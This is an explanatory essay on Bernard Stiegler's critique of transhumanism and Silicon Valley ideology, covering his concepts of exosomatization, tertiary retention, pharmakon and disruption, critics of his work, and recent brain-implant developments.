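# Bernard Stiegler's critique of transhumanism and Silicon Valley ideology

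## Who Stiegler was and what he argued against

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology who, in his last years, attacked transhumanism as the ideology of Silicon Valley. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Stiegler argued that humans have always lived by making artificial organs outside the body, a process he called exosomatization. He thought there was no human nature for technology to spoil, unlike better-known opponents of transhumanism such as Francis Fukuyama, who defends one in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). For Stiegler, the real dispute was over who chooses among these artificial organs and by what criteria.

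### Life and works

Stiegler came to philosophy in prison. He had left school early, joined the Communist Party, quit it in 1976 and run a jazz bar. He was then jailed for robbery, according to the magazine Ballast's introduction to a 2019 interview with him. He studied philosophy by correspondence while serving his sentence in Toulouse and Muret between 1978 and 1983. Jacques Derrida later supervised his doctorate, which he finished in 1993.

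The first volume of Stiegler's *Technics and Time* (1994) takes its subtitle, *The Fault of Epimetheus*, from a Greek myth that Plato tells in the *Protagoras*. The titan Epimetheus gives fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and the crafts for them. Stiegler uses the myth to argue that humans have no quality of their own prior to the things they make. *Bernard Stiegler's The Age of Disruption*, an introduction for management scholars, describes the result as a philosophy of technology that denies humans the privileged place almost every other theory grants them. Stiegler therefore did not accuse transhumanists of tampering with the human essence.

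In 2005 Stiegler and four others founded Ars Industrialis, a group concerned with the politics of technology. In 2006 he set up the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, and in 2010 he started a philosophy school in the village of Épineuil-le-Fleuriel. None of these rejected technology. In the interview *From Libidinal Economy to the Ecology of the Spirit* (2012), Stiegler told the philosopher Frédéric Neyrat that the world would only become more industrial, and that the task was to think about industry differently, without trying to limit it.

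Stiegler's attack on transhumanism comes in his late work. Biennale Warszawa's *What is to be done?* describes these books as a new approach to political economy, following a middle period on consumer capitalism. *The Age of Disruption*, published in French in 2016 and in English in 2019, is mainly about technical change too fast for law, education and custom to absorb, which Stiegler calls disruption. The chapter titles listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online mention madness, dreams, Michel Foucault and the death drive, but not transhumanism. *The Neganthropocene* (2018) collects essays and talks on the economy he wanted to replace the present one. He addresses transhumanism most directly in the *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020), four yearly courses given in China, which Daniel Ross edited and translated. He reads Marx and Heidegger together in the 2016 course and discusses platforms,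 neuroscience and brain implants in the 2018 course.

### What transhumanists hold, and what Kurzweil predicts

Critics tend to define transhumanism by its most extravagant hope. Herbrechter (2025), in *Qui était l'humain?*, puts the word "philosophy" in scare quotes and gives its aim as augmenting humans until they are immortal, or nearly so. Transhumanists describe themselves more broadly. The Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group first drafted in 1998 and its successors later revised, lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth as limits to overcome. It also warns of serious risks from the misuse of new technologies, and supports giving individuals wide personal choice, within a responsible policy, over whether and how to enhance themselves. Stiegler's main disagreement is with this last position, because he suspected that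 in practice whoever sells artificial organs would make the choice.

Transhumanism had organisations before it had a mass audience. Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) gives the main dates: the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University in California in 2008. These organisations span academic philosophy and business, and an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the other.

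Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early reading machines for blind people, popularized the idea of the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already written of a coming Singularity, at which a superhuman intelligence would appear. As the French text *Silicon Valley* retells it, that intelligence would be the last machine humans invent, since it would design all the later ones. Kurzweil argues that each generation of information technology helps engineers build the next, so the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially. He expects the same pattern in every field that turns into information technology, including medicine. On this basis, he predicts that a machine will pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year will be a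 billion times greater than all present human intelligence.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. It also describes an intermediate step that bears closely on Stiegler's worries, for Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s microscopic devices in the blood vessels of the brain will connect the cortex to computers outside the head. Kurzweil does not picture machines replacing people. He pictures people merging with machines and becoming much more intelligent by doing so. (Stiegler uses the word "singularity" too, in nearly the opposite sense, for what is unique and escapes calculation. With a capital letter it means Kurzweil's event.)

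In 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering. The appointment greatly strengthened the idea that transhumanism was the creed of Silicon Valley, perhaps more than it should have. Google had many directors of engineering, and Kurzweil's job was to work on software that understands language. Google was comfortable employing the person best known for predicting the Singularity, but hiring him does not show that its managers based their plans on his timeline.

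Singularity University is better evidence of an organised effort to spread the outlook. It sold courses and conferences on fast-growing technologies to executives and entrepreneurs, and was never an accredited university. Hubert Boët calls it a "global knowledge enterprise" in the subtitle of his thesis, *La Singularity University* (2020).

A French edition of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had been on sale since 2007 under the title *Humanité 2.0*, with the subtitle "the Bible of change". In July 2015 the news site Rue89 announced that Singularity University was coming to Paris. Pope Francis had just published *Laudato si'*, his encyclical on the environment, and the city was preparing to host the COP21 climate summit that December. The philosopher Anne Alombert, who builds on Stiegler's work, noted the coincidence in *Des «fins de l'homme» à l'«invention de l'homme»* (2016). She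 wrote that France was hearing from two popes at once, since "the pope" was also Kurzweil's nickname. Francis preached restraint to save the common home, while Kurzweil promised to lift the limits of the body. She found it strange that projects for immortality should flourish in societies unable to look after the planet. Her observation is about timing, and a transhumanist could fairly answer that societies can work on both ageing and the climate. But it helps explain why a French philosopher in 2016 might treat transhumanism as a political matter and no longer as science fiction.

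### Four terms

Stiegler's argument depends on a small vocabulary, most of it borrowed and then stretched.

Technics is Stiegler's word for everything humans make and use, from flint tools to writing to computers. In the first Nanjing lecture he includes language, because it too is a social product outside any one body. A kitchen knife, for example, does work that teeth and nails do badly, the cook's hand has to learn it, and the household has rules about who may pick it up. For Stiegler, these three levels (bodily organs, artificial organs and social rules) always change together, and it is a mistake to study the knife alone.

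Tertiary retention is memory stored in objects. The term extends an analysis by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. In *Organology of Platform capitalism* (2018), his own English text of his Nanjing lecture, Stiegler explains it using the example of listening to the lecture. To follow a sentence, a listener must hold on to its beginning while hearing its end. Husserl called this primary retention, and it is part of perception. What the listener remembers the next day is secondary retention. The two interact because past experience selects what a person catches now, so no two people hear quite the same lecture. Stiegler adds a third layer, the notebook or phone recording that keeps the lecture when nobody is thinking of it. Any made object keeps some trace of how people made or used it, but writing and recordings are made to store memory. These stored memories shape what people go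 on to notice and expect, so whoever controls them has some hold over attention.

A pharmakon is both a remedy and a poison. The Greek word comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to an Egyptian king as a drug for memory, and the king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their own memory. Stiegler thinks both are right. Writing made geometry, history and philosophy possible, but it also gave the sophists, the paid teachers of persuasion whom Plato opposed, a new way to manipulate people. His most everyday example, in *From Psychopower to Neuropower*, is a child's blanket or teddy bear, the first pharmakon in anyone's life. It helps the child bear the mother's absence, but the child can also come to depend on it too much. Stiegler thinks every technical object has this double character. He adds in the 2018 lecture that the poison comes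 from the social arrangements around a technology, not from the technology alone, so by his own reasoning he cannot condemn a brain implant simply for being one.

Proletarianization, the last of the four, is the loss of knowledge that occurs when people's knowledge moves into machines and nobody learns it again. Stiegler's model is Marx's factory worker, such as a weaver whose skill passes into the power loom and who is left to mind it. He thinks Marx and Engels rediscovered in the industrial machine what Socrates had said about writing. In his account, nineteenth-century workers lost their know-how, twentieth-century consumers lost the knowledge of how to live as marketing took over their habits, and theoretical knowledge is being lost in the twenty-first. Stiegler uses Marx freely here, since his definition can include a well-paid engineer, while Marx's proletarians are first of all people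 who own no means of production and must sell their labour.

Stiegler's example from software is the spell-checker, which he takes from Frédéric Kaplan, a digital humanities researcher. Kaplan pointed out that Google auctions words to advertisers and that a misspelled word is worth little at auction. Correcting a search query therefore helps the user and also gives Google a word it can sell. Stiegler suggests, without giving measurements, that constant correction could make people so careless about spelling that the software would no longer have reliable words to calculate with. This concern about software is less convincing now that language models easily read misspelled text, but a writer who never has to correct a word may well forget how to spell it.

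### Whom Stiegler names

French writers often made Kurzweil the face of transhumanism, but Stiegler's lectures are not a reply to him. In the opening lecture of 2016, Stiegler calls transhumanism an ideology and also a kind of marketing, with its own "University of the Singularity". He quotes nothing from the university's courses or founders.

The closing lecture of 2018 is longer and angrier. In it, Stiegler speaks of transhumanist "storytelling", and Ross's note to the word refers readers to Christian Salmon's book on the use of stories in business and politics. Stiegler also singles out the "extropian" perspective as naïve and nihilistic. The extropians were a Californian circle around the philosopher Max More, who from the late 1980s used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy (disorder). Stiegler doesn't answer them in detail in the lecture, although their idea deserved it as a rival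 to his own theory against entropy.

The only defender of enhancement the lecture names is Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher and the author of *Better than Human* (2011). Stiegler says he is building on a critique of Buchanan that he presented at Berkeley six years earlier, but he does not repeat it. Buchanan is an odd choice, because he describes his position as opposition to the opponents of enhancement and does not predict the Singularity. One of his main arguments, that literacy and numeracy were already enhancements of the human mind, is also very close to what Stiegler himself says about writing.

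In another lecture of the same course, Stiegler dismisses posthumanism as a false question and treats transhumanism as much the same thing. Herbrechter warns against this confusion, because academic posthumanism is mostly a critique of the idea of "man" and has no programme for improving people. Stiegler had more in common with this academic posthumanism than his tone suggests, since he says in that lecture that he has always rejected the humanist way of posing questions.

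These lectures do not discuss Kurzweil's arguments, including the exponential curve, the predictions for 2029 and 2045, and the case for merging with machines. The notes to the closing lecture of 2018 cite Buchanan's book but nothing by Kurzweil. Two of Stiegler's readers, Alombert and Mróz, do name Kurzweil, and Mróz cites his *How to Create a Mind* (2012) in *A Stieglerianesque Critique of Transhumanism*.

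The lectures are limited as a rebuttal of Kurzweil because they do not help readers judge whether machines will surpass human intelligence by 2045. But Stiegler's argument does not depend on that forecast being wrong. He is concerned about who would decide what goes into people's heads, and this concern becomes more pressing if Kurzweil's dates are right.

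## Stiegler's account of disruption and Silicon Valley

In *The Age of Disruption*, Stiegler argues that technical change now moves too fast to leave anyone much choice. Erkan's (2019) review of the book, *Societies of Disindividuated Hyper-Control*, quotes him as writing on page 8 that disruption "moves quicker than any will", including the will of political and economic leaders. A library summary of the French paperback, *Dans la disruption* (2018), is more critical of the firms, describing "lords of economic war" who outrun societies in order to impose their own models on them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since executives who cannot keep up with disruption can hardly be directing it. Perhaps Stiegler meant that each firm chooses speed to beat its rivals and then none can risk slowing down. If so, competition matters more, and the beliefs of particular founders less, than he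 often suggests.

The term "disruption" comes from business, where it was mostly a compliment. In the 1990s the management scholar Clayton Christensen used "disruptive" for cheap, simple products that enter at the bottom of a market and eventually ruin the established firms. Stiegler keeps the word but uses it for damage to law, schooling and custom. In a January 2017 seminar, he called disruption "the extreme stage of rationalization", a limit with only the unknown beyond it.

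### The missing second stage

In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler argues that new technologies have always done damage first. They suspend the rules and habits that fitted the old tools and make people stupid for a while, because what people knew how to do no longer works. Normally a second stage follows, in which people interpret what has happened and build the new tool into their laws, schools and manners. Stiegler calls the whole process "doubly epokhal redoubling", from the Greek *epokhē*, a suspension. It is only after the second stage that people share an epoch, by which he mainly means a common set of expectations about the future.

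Printing is an example. Gutenberg was printing by about 1450, and the pamphlets of the Reformation helped to break up the western Church within a century. Amid much bloodshed, Europeans developed censorship, schooling and scientific journals around the press before Britain passed its first copyright statute in 1710.

Stiegler dates the digital shock from 1993, when the World Wide Web opened to everyone, and thinks the second stage has not come. He writes that the digital age has dissolved much of the old legal order and "failed to provide a new state of law". He calls the result an "absence of epoch" (page 153 of *The Age of Disruption*).

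The European Union's AI Act is a fair test of this, and the evidence is mixed. The EU adopted the act in 2024, only 31 years after Stiegler's starting date, so legislators responded far more quickly than they did to print. But the Commission wrote its April 2021 draft with narrow systems in mind. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the bill had passed.

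In the meantime, Stiegler says, people feel a kind of madness, by which he means several things. One is the loss of any reason to hope. On page 173 he describes people who carry "a negative protention of a becoming without future" and would rather not know it. ("Protention" is Husserl's word for expectation.) Another is recklessness. Bilmes (2019), in *Daring to Hope for the Improbable*, explains that Stiegler follows Peter Sloterdijk in seeing modern capitalism as training people to lose their inhibitions, with Dostoyevsky's murderer Raskolnikov as an early case. Stiegler also thinks it mad to treat reasoning as nothing but calculation, an ambition he traces to Descartes and Leibniz. Sometimes he means madness literally. Gerald Moore (2020) calls the book unusually autobiographical, and in it Stiegler describes phoning a clinic for help in August 2014 because he was waking every night with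 suicidal thoughts.

The phrase "new barbarism" comes from Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who used it in 1944 when writing about Hollywood and the rest of what they called the culture industry. In *The Age of Disruption*, Stiegler (2019) extends their argument to digital automation, which they could not have foreseen. He also connects it with actual killings, but this part of his argument is much weaker. Erkan's review mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001, Richard Durn's murder of town councillors at Nanterre in 2002 and the *Charlie Hebdo* attack of 2015. The first two happened before Facebook existed, and terrorists killed more people in western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s than they have since the Web opened. If disruption drives such violence, it must do so less directly than Stiegler describes.

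### How Google does it

Stiegler writes that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon are "literally disintegrating" the societies that came out of the Enlightenment. His argument is easiest to follow in detail in the case of Google.

Google auctions the words in search queries to advertisers. It ranks the ads by the size of the bid and by its own estimate of how useful each ad will be, including how likely the user is to click. "Mortgage" therefore costs much more than "sonnet". Frédéric Kaplan, whose point about spell-checkers Stiegler borrowed, named this business "linguistic capitalism". Google has the same motive for correcting queries as for completing them with words that advertisers want. Speakers have always changed their language by using it, but Kaplan worries that a company that sells words to advertisers now takes part in every change.

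Profiling goes further, and Stiegler describes it in three steps. First, people produce records of themselves (searches, ratings, messages) and hand them over in the same act. The firm's software then uses these records to decide what each person sees of the others, and so intervenes in how a group comes to share meanings. Finally, because the software responds almost at once, it alters what people remember and expect, and eventually what they do. Television gathered viewers into a crowd by showing them the same programme, but a network can address its members individually while still herding them. Stiegler concludes that firms can now "remotely control, one by one, the members of a network".

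He offers no measurements for this, and the best available ones support only part of it. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. So the ranking software does hold attention, as Stiegler says, but "remote control" looks like an exaggeration, at least for political opinions over a few months. The experiment could not measure how ten years of ranked feeds affect someone who grew up with them.

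### Anderson's "end of theory"

In "The End of Theory" (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued from Google's success that anyone with enough data can find correlations and act on them without knowing why they hold. Google ranked web pages by counting the links to them and translated between languages without a theory of grammar. Anderson thought that the sciences would adopt the same approach and that the old method of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete, and he welcomed the change.

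Stiegler takes Anderson's argument more seriously than most critics did. He thinks Anderson had correctly noticed that software can now analyse data so fast that nobody stops to judge the results. His reply uses Kant's distinction between understanding, which sorts experience into categories, and reason, which draws the results together and interprets them. Stiegler says a computer automates the sorting, making new records out of old ones. But records usually allow more than one reading, and somebody has to choose between the readings, sometimes by inventing a new category. Other people who know the field must then accept or reject that category. Stiegler allows that software may certify routine results, but he denies that it can ever do the work of reason. His case against transhumanism also relies on this claim.

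He supports the point about speed by noting that digital signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, some four million times faster than nerve impulses. The arithmetic is right for a nerve signal moving at 50 metres a second. But the comparison shows very little, because faster signals do not necessarily lead to faster decisions, such as a parliament's decision to pass a law.

A better argument comes from Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into the search box, with no model of the disease. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Part of the trouble was that Google kept changing its search engine, so searches no longer indicated what they had before, and somebody needed to ask why the correlation held. Anderson's claim about translation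 has held up much better, since today's language models translate very well without any hand-written grammar. His mistake was to treat a good way of building products as a replacement for explanation. Even counting links rests on the theory that a link is a sort of recommendation.

### The ideology and the machines

Stiegler sees Silicon Valley's ideology as a form of market libertarianism. Its adherents trust markets over governments, regard public institutions as obstacles to get round, and expect a technical fix for most social problems. On page 113 he calls it "Hayekian ultra-libertarianism", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and in Erkan's reading he thinks that even left-wing hackers have not escaped it. Hayek's ideas fit Google poorly, because he argued that useful knowledge is scattered and local and that no central planner could collect it, whereas Google's business consists largely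 of collecting it. Stiegler also held that knowledge is local, so he was closer to Hayek on this point than his use of the label suggests.

The book's passage on transhumanism, around page 296, is part of an argument with the left. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto calling on socialists to speed up technology and recover the ambition to master it. Stiegler replies that this is the same superficial wish for enhancement that motivates transhumanists. His objection therefore extends beyond rich libertarians to some of the left. His translator, Daniel Ross, takes a similar view in the interview *Technics Time and the Internation*, where he groups transhumanism, accelerationism and disruption together as "technophilic ideologies" and adds that hatred of technology offers no answer either.

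Stiegler argued that the internet will pull societies apart unless people develop a politics, and habits of attention, to go with it. He did not object to the technology itself. While preparing the lecture that became *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he looked up single-celled organisms on Google and Wikipedia, and he remarks there on how much Wikipedia depends on bots. He wanted free software, which anyone may inspect and change, to be the model for organising work in general. He also admired a French scheme dating from 1936 that supports performers and film workers between jobs, and wanted to extend it to anyone who uses the time to learn and contributes to a worthwhile project.

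Later writers have applied Stiegler's analysis to particular billionaires. In an essay for Biennale Warszawa, Michał Krzykawski treats digital libertarianism as a more radical version of the turn that Thatcher and Reagan began, and cites the investor Peter Thiel's 2009 wish for an "escape from politics in all its forms". Ross's *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis* (2021) has a chapter called "The Question of Elon Musk and the Aporia of Sustainability".

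Later events in American politics complicate this account. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, and he paid for much of J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Musk spent the first months of 2025 inside the federal government, cutting its agencies. Musk's case fits the idea of contempt for public institutions well enough, but neither man fits the idea of an escape from politics. A theory in which firms simply outrun the state needs to explain what happens when their owners help to run it.

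Others have turned to generative AI, which Stiegler did not live to see in its present form. Ross's memorial lecture *Too Soon / Too Late* (2024) extends the discussion to ChatGPT. Anne Alombert fears that readers surrounded by images and texts they cannot trust will stop believing any of them. People would then no longer share even a record of what has happened, which would be a concrete form of the absence of epoch.

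### Where Florian comes from

Much of the emotional force of *The Age of Disruption* comes from a fifteen-year-old boy named Florian. Stiegler quotes him near the beginning, returns to him throughout and calls him his "silent interlocutor". Florian says that he and his friends no longer dream of having a family, a trade or ideals, as their elders did, because they are sure they will be "the last generation, or one of the last, before the end".

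*A última geração antes do fim* (Nolasco, 2023), a master's dissertation built around these few lines, traces them to page 7 of *L'Effondrement du temps* ("The Collapse of Time"), published in 2006 under the collective name L'Impansable. The iPhone did not exist in 2006, and Facebook opened to the general public only that September. A boy who was fifteen then was about twenty-five when Stiegler's book came out, so his words are poor evidence of what smartphones and social networks did to teenagers. He also doesn't mention technology in the passage.

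Nolasco also warns against judging a whole generation by one teenager's words. Florian only reports what his friends say. She observes that some of what he has given up is a conventional middle-class future his elders had planned for him, which a person can give up without despairing.

Stiegler may still have been right about young people's mood. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and found that three quarters thought the future frightening and more than half thought humanity was doomed. Stiegler counts ecological fear among the causes of the madness he describes, and he would probably say that disruption keeps societies from dealing with the climate, but neither Florian's words nor the survey establishes that link.

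### Jargon and certainty

The historian of science Alexandre Moatti sharply attacks Stiegler's way of working in *Bernard Stiegler* (2017), an article for the blog Carnet Zilsel. He counts more than thirty books since 1994 and some 300 online videos in eight years. Journalists could not gain distance from Stiegler's work when a new book appeared every nine months, he says, and the academic writing on him was more tribal than critical. He describes terms such as "tertiary digital retentions" as rallying words for people already convinced, and complains of analogies stretched much too far. Moatti does not dismiss the early philosophy, but he argues that for about five years Stiegler had been using its prestige to support public statements closer to ideology than to reasoned thought.

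One of Stiegler's footnotes partly supports the charge. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* he says that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, excused himself after the 2008 crash by arguing that nobody can theorize about an automated financial system. He then lists catastrophes that he attributes to Greenspan's dogmas in the subprime era, "from making Madoff chairman of NASDAQ to the decision not to rescue Lehman Brothers". But the fraudster Bernard Madoff chaired NASDAQ in the early 1990s, long before the subprime boom, and Greenspan had left the Federal Reserve more than two years before Lehman failed. Greenspan actually told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his own theory, and that the risk models had used data only from good years. With more care, Stiegler could have used that testimony to argue against Anderson.

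Sympathetic readers have a related complaint. Gerald Moore's *Crediting Stiegler* (2024) introduces a set of essays on him, several by former collaborators, including Moore. David-François Sebbah hears an "almost oracular tone" in the later books. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy says that from about 2010 Stiegler coined terms without developing them into concepts, and referred readers for the details to other books that were just as sketchy or never appeared. This fault is worse in Stiegler than it would be in another philosopher, because he accused computational capitalism of "blind certainty" and then wrote with very little doubt himself.

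Moore does not deny it. In Stiegler's defence, he argues that Stiegler was exhausted, and he uses Stiegler's own ideas to explain the effects of exhaustion. Stiegler often cited the anthropologist Gregory Bateson on the alcoholic who cannot stop drinking because drinking has become part of who he is. Moore suggests that people under too much strain hold on to their convictions in the same way, and that Stiegler might well have done so after years of announcing a catastrophe to little effect. Moore also draws on the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem, who held that a sick person clings to the few conditions in which he can still function.

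This is humane and quite plausible as biography, but it is a weak defence of the books. A tired man's claims still need evidence, and the same diagnosis would excuse the executives whose certainty Stiegler attacked. Moore partly accepts this, since he says that staying faithful to Stiegler's ideas will mean giving up some of Stiegler's certainties.

In private Stiegler was less sure of himself. According to Moore, he sometimes dismissed his main practical experiment as a failure, though he blamed the funding and the politicians. The project brought residents and researchers together in Plaine Commune, north of Paris. Its most visible result was a clinic, run by the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière, for families whose small children spent too long in front of screens. The staff and parents realised that exhausted carers were handing over tablets because they had no other help, so they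 set up a babysitting network. The network is small compared with the end of an epoch, but it is a fair example of the second stage that Stiegler said was missing.

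## Exosomatization, or life continued through artificial organs

Speaking in Nanjing in 2016, Stiegler equated exosomatization, the making of artificial organs outside the body, with technics and described it as "a continuation of life by means other than life". Evolution had always produced organs such as gills, wings and eyes, but between two and three million years ago the ancestors of modern humans began to make organs outside their bodies. A person can lend a stone blade, improve it or leave it to a grandchild, whereas a crab cannot take off its claw and lend it to another crab.

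People cannot survive a northern winter without clothing and fire, so calling such things "organs" is more than a figure of speech. Yet a blade is made of dead matter, and Stiegler calls such objects "organized inorganic matter" because neither physics nor biology explains how they develop. He credits Marx with noticing this gap. In *Capital*, Marx remarked that Darwin had interested people in the history of plant and animal organs, and asked for a similar history of human tools. Stiegler took up the request in a lecture in Nanjing on 3 May 2018, for the bicentenary of Marx's birth, relying mainly on the statistician Alfred Lotka.

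### Leroi-Gourhan and Lotka

Stiegler takes his archaeology from the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who argued in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65) that the cortex expanded in step with the development of stone tools. In Stiegler's retelling, the cortex stopped changing by the time of the Neanderthals, some 300,000 years ago, while tools went on diversifying. Much later, people began to record the contents of their minds in cave paintings, and such marks eventually led to writing. For Stiegler, even a plain flint is a tertiary retention because it passes on a memory that neither genes nor nerves carry. Archaeologists who chip stone themselves can work out from the flint's scars how its maker struck it.

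Later finds partly support Leroi-Gourhan. In 2015 archaeologists reported stone tools from Lomekwi in Kenya that are 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of the genus *Homo*, so toolmaking probably began before brains grew large. But the brain kept changing for longer than he thought. Neubauer and colleagues (2018) compared fossil skulls and found that the human brain reached its present rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. It is also hard to tell whether toolmaking led to larger brains or the reverse, since diet and group size were changing too.

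Lotka, an American who also worked in mathematical biology, supplied the term "exosomatic". According to Ross, Stiegler came to it late. In a 1945 paper, "The Law of Evolution as a Maximal Principle", Lotka distinguished between receptors, which take in information; effectors, which act on the world; and adjustors, which fit actions to the creature's needs. People have extended their receptors with telescopes and their effectors with engines and guns. But "the development of the adjustors has lagged so far behind", Lotka wrote, that human efforts now produce the reverse of what people want. He was writing as the Second World War ended, and he cited an international report on the war's effects on civilians. In his memorial lecture, Ross reproduces the passage with Stiegler's highlighting.

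Lotka also explained why tools advance so steadily. Biologists disagreed about whether bodies evolve in any set direction, but he thought tools plainly do, because people record what they know and their successors start from there. Wisdom about how to use the tools does not accumulate in the same way. Stiegler agrees, but thinks Lotka failed to see that every artificial organ is a pharmakon, able to harm as well as help, in peacetime as much as in war. For example, Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the American government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

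### The reading brain

Reading is Stiegler's best example, because neuroscientists have studied it closely. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so no reading organ has had time to evolve. Maryanne Wolf writes in *Proust and the Squid* (2007) that "we were never born to read". Reading instead depends on what the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "neuronal recycling". As a child learns letters and their sounds, a patch of the left visual cortex that had been recognizing faces and objects begins to recognize written words. With practice this becomes automatic, and the child can attend to what the text means.

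Dehaene and colleagues (2010) tested this by scanning 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read and 22 had learned only as adults. The better people read, the more strongly the patch responded to writing, even in those who had learned late. It also responded slightly less to faces, so reading had taken over a little of the space once used for faces.

Stiegler draws a political conclusion from this research. A book is useful only to someone whose brain has reorganized itself through learning to read, and every generation has to learn again. A society could therefore keep all its libraries and lose the ability to use them within a lifetime, which is why Stiegler treats schools as part of human evolution.

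The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux objects to the idea of "language genes" because one of them, FoxP2, also occurs in animals that do not speak, and he looks to culture to explain what genes do not determine. Stiegler would go further and start with tools, because he thinks culture could appear only once people were making them. That claim seems too strong, since humpback whales, which have no tools, pass songs from one population to another.

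Wolf fears that people who read mainly on screens will lose the ability to read deeply. Stiegler took her warning seriously but sensibly added that "we must not unduly dramatize it". Delgado and colleagues (2018) pooled 54 studies and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens. But such studies mostly test a single reading session, so they cannot show how ten years of reading on a phone affects a child.

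### Second endosomatization

In the closing lecture of his 2018 course, Stiegler says that after making organs outside the body for millions of years, people have begun to put them inside it. He calls the industrial form of this "second endosomatization" to distinguish it from the biological growth of organs.

Surgeons have long implanted pacemakers and hearing devices, but Stiegler thinks a brain implant is new because it puts memory made in a factory, to a standard pattern, into the organ of memory itself. Readers spend years taking in what books contain, and each remembers different things from the same novel. An implant might replace that work, and people with the same chip could have the same file. Stiegler mentions the film *The Final Cut* (2004), in which parents buy implants that record a child's whole life, and an editor cuts the footage for the funeral.

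Stiegler thought the change brought by implants might be very large. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon had described three ways individuals form: as crystals, as living things, and as people within societies. Stiegler thought implants would "probably" add a fourth. He declined to list their benefits and harms because he thought nobody had yet worked out how to judge them.

Brain implants in 2026 mostly help people with paralysis to move or communicate. China approved Neuracle's NEO system in March. Liu Qiyu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that a Shanghai hospital carried out the first commercial implantation in July, on a man who had lost some use of his hand in a car accident. In November, Elon Musk's company Neuralink received permission for a larger trial in people with the paralysing disease ALS. Its device decodes the movements a person intends. Silverman (2026)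 notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device remains experimental.

Information therefore flows mostly from the brain to a machine. An exception is the Cortec implant that Alexander (2026) describes in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, which lets a stroke patient control a computer and also stimulates his brain to help him recover movement. Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to what Stiegler had in mind when they stimulated the hippocampus of epilepsy patients and improved their recall by about a third. But they used patterns recorded from each patient's own brain, so they did not standardize the patients' memories.

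Stiegler's more general complaint is that firms now control the making of organs and work for short-term profit. Second Sight, which made retinal implants, is already a clear example. It stopped making the implants in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year. More than 350 people around the world were left with obsolete devices in their eyes and little prospect of repairs.

### Enhancement and the posthuman

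Transhumanists could accept nearly everything so far, including Stiegler's remark that the brain has always augmented itself, but they disagree with him about what augmentation is. They usually picture it as adding a capacity that a person lacked. Stiegler thinks that people also lose something in the process, and that they gain a power only by learning to use it. In his view, people think because they are incomplete, so he does not regard incompleteness as a defect to remove. He cites the Japanese artist Masaki Fujihata for the idea that the mind evolves through "the conquest of imperfection".

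In the sixth lecture of 2018, Stiegler argues against posthumanism that nobody starts out self-governing. People become so by taking in rules and techniques from outside and making them their own, just as a pianist who practises scales until they are automatic can then improvise. In a typical posthuman story, by contrast, people ran their own lives until machines got inside them and took over. For Stiegler, a machine inside the body need not end self-government, which depends on whether people still learn and who decides what the machines are for. He accuses posthumanists of ignoring both the loss of knowledge and the economic choices that automation opens up, and he offers free software as an example of automation that leaves people more independent.

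This is a fair criticism of *Blade Runner*, which he mentions, and of much futurist journalism, but not of Donna Haraway, whose "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) is probably the best-known text in the field. She wrote at length about women in electronics factories and about how new technology was making work less secure.

### Berry's third category

Digital systems may need a third category besides inside and outside the body. David Berry (2018), in *Infrasomatization, the Datanthropocene and the Negantropic University*, proposes "infrasomatization" for algorithms that work as infrastructure. He sees a phone less as a tool than as a gateway to systems that are too big for its owner to perceive and that shape how people think and act together. He fears that one computational way of reasoning will replace the separate kinds of reasoning used in law, education and the media, making society brittle.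 His fear gained some support in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day.

This objection to Stiegler is only half right, because his scheme always included social organizations alongside bodies and tools. In the bicentenary lecture he describes "exorganisms", groups that live by their artificial organs and compete as species do. These range from tribes and cities to "brands and conglomerates", so the concept can describe Google.

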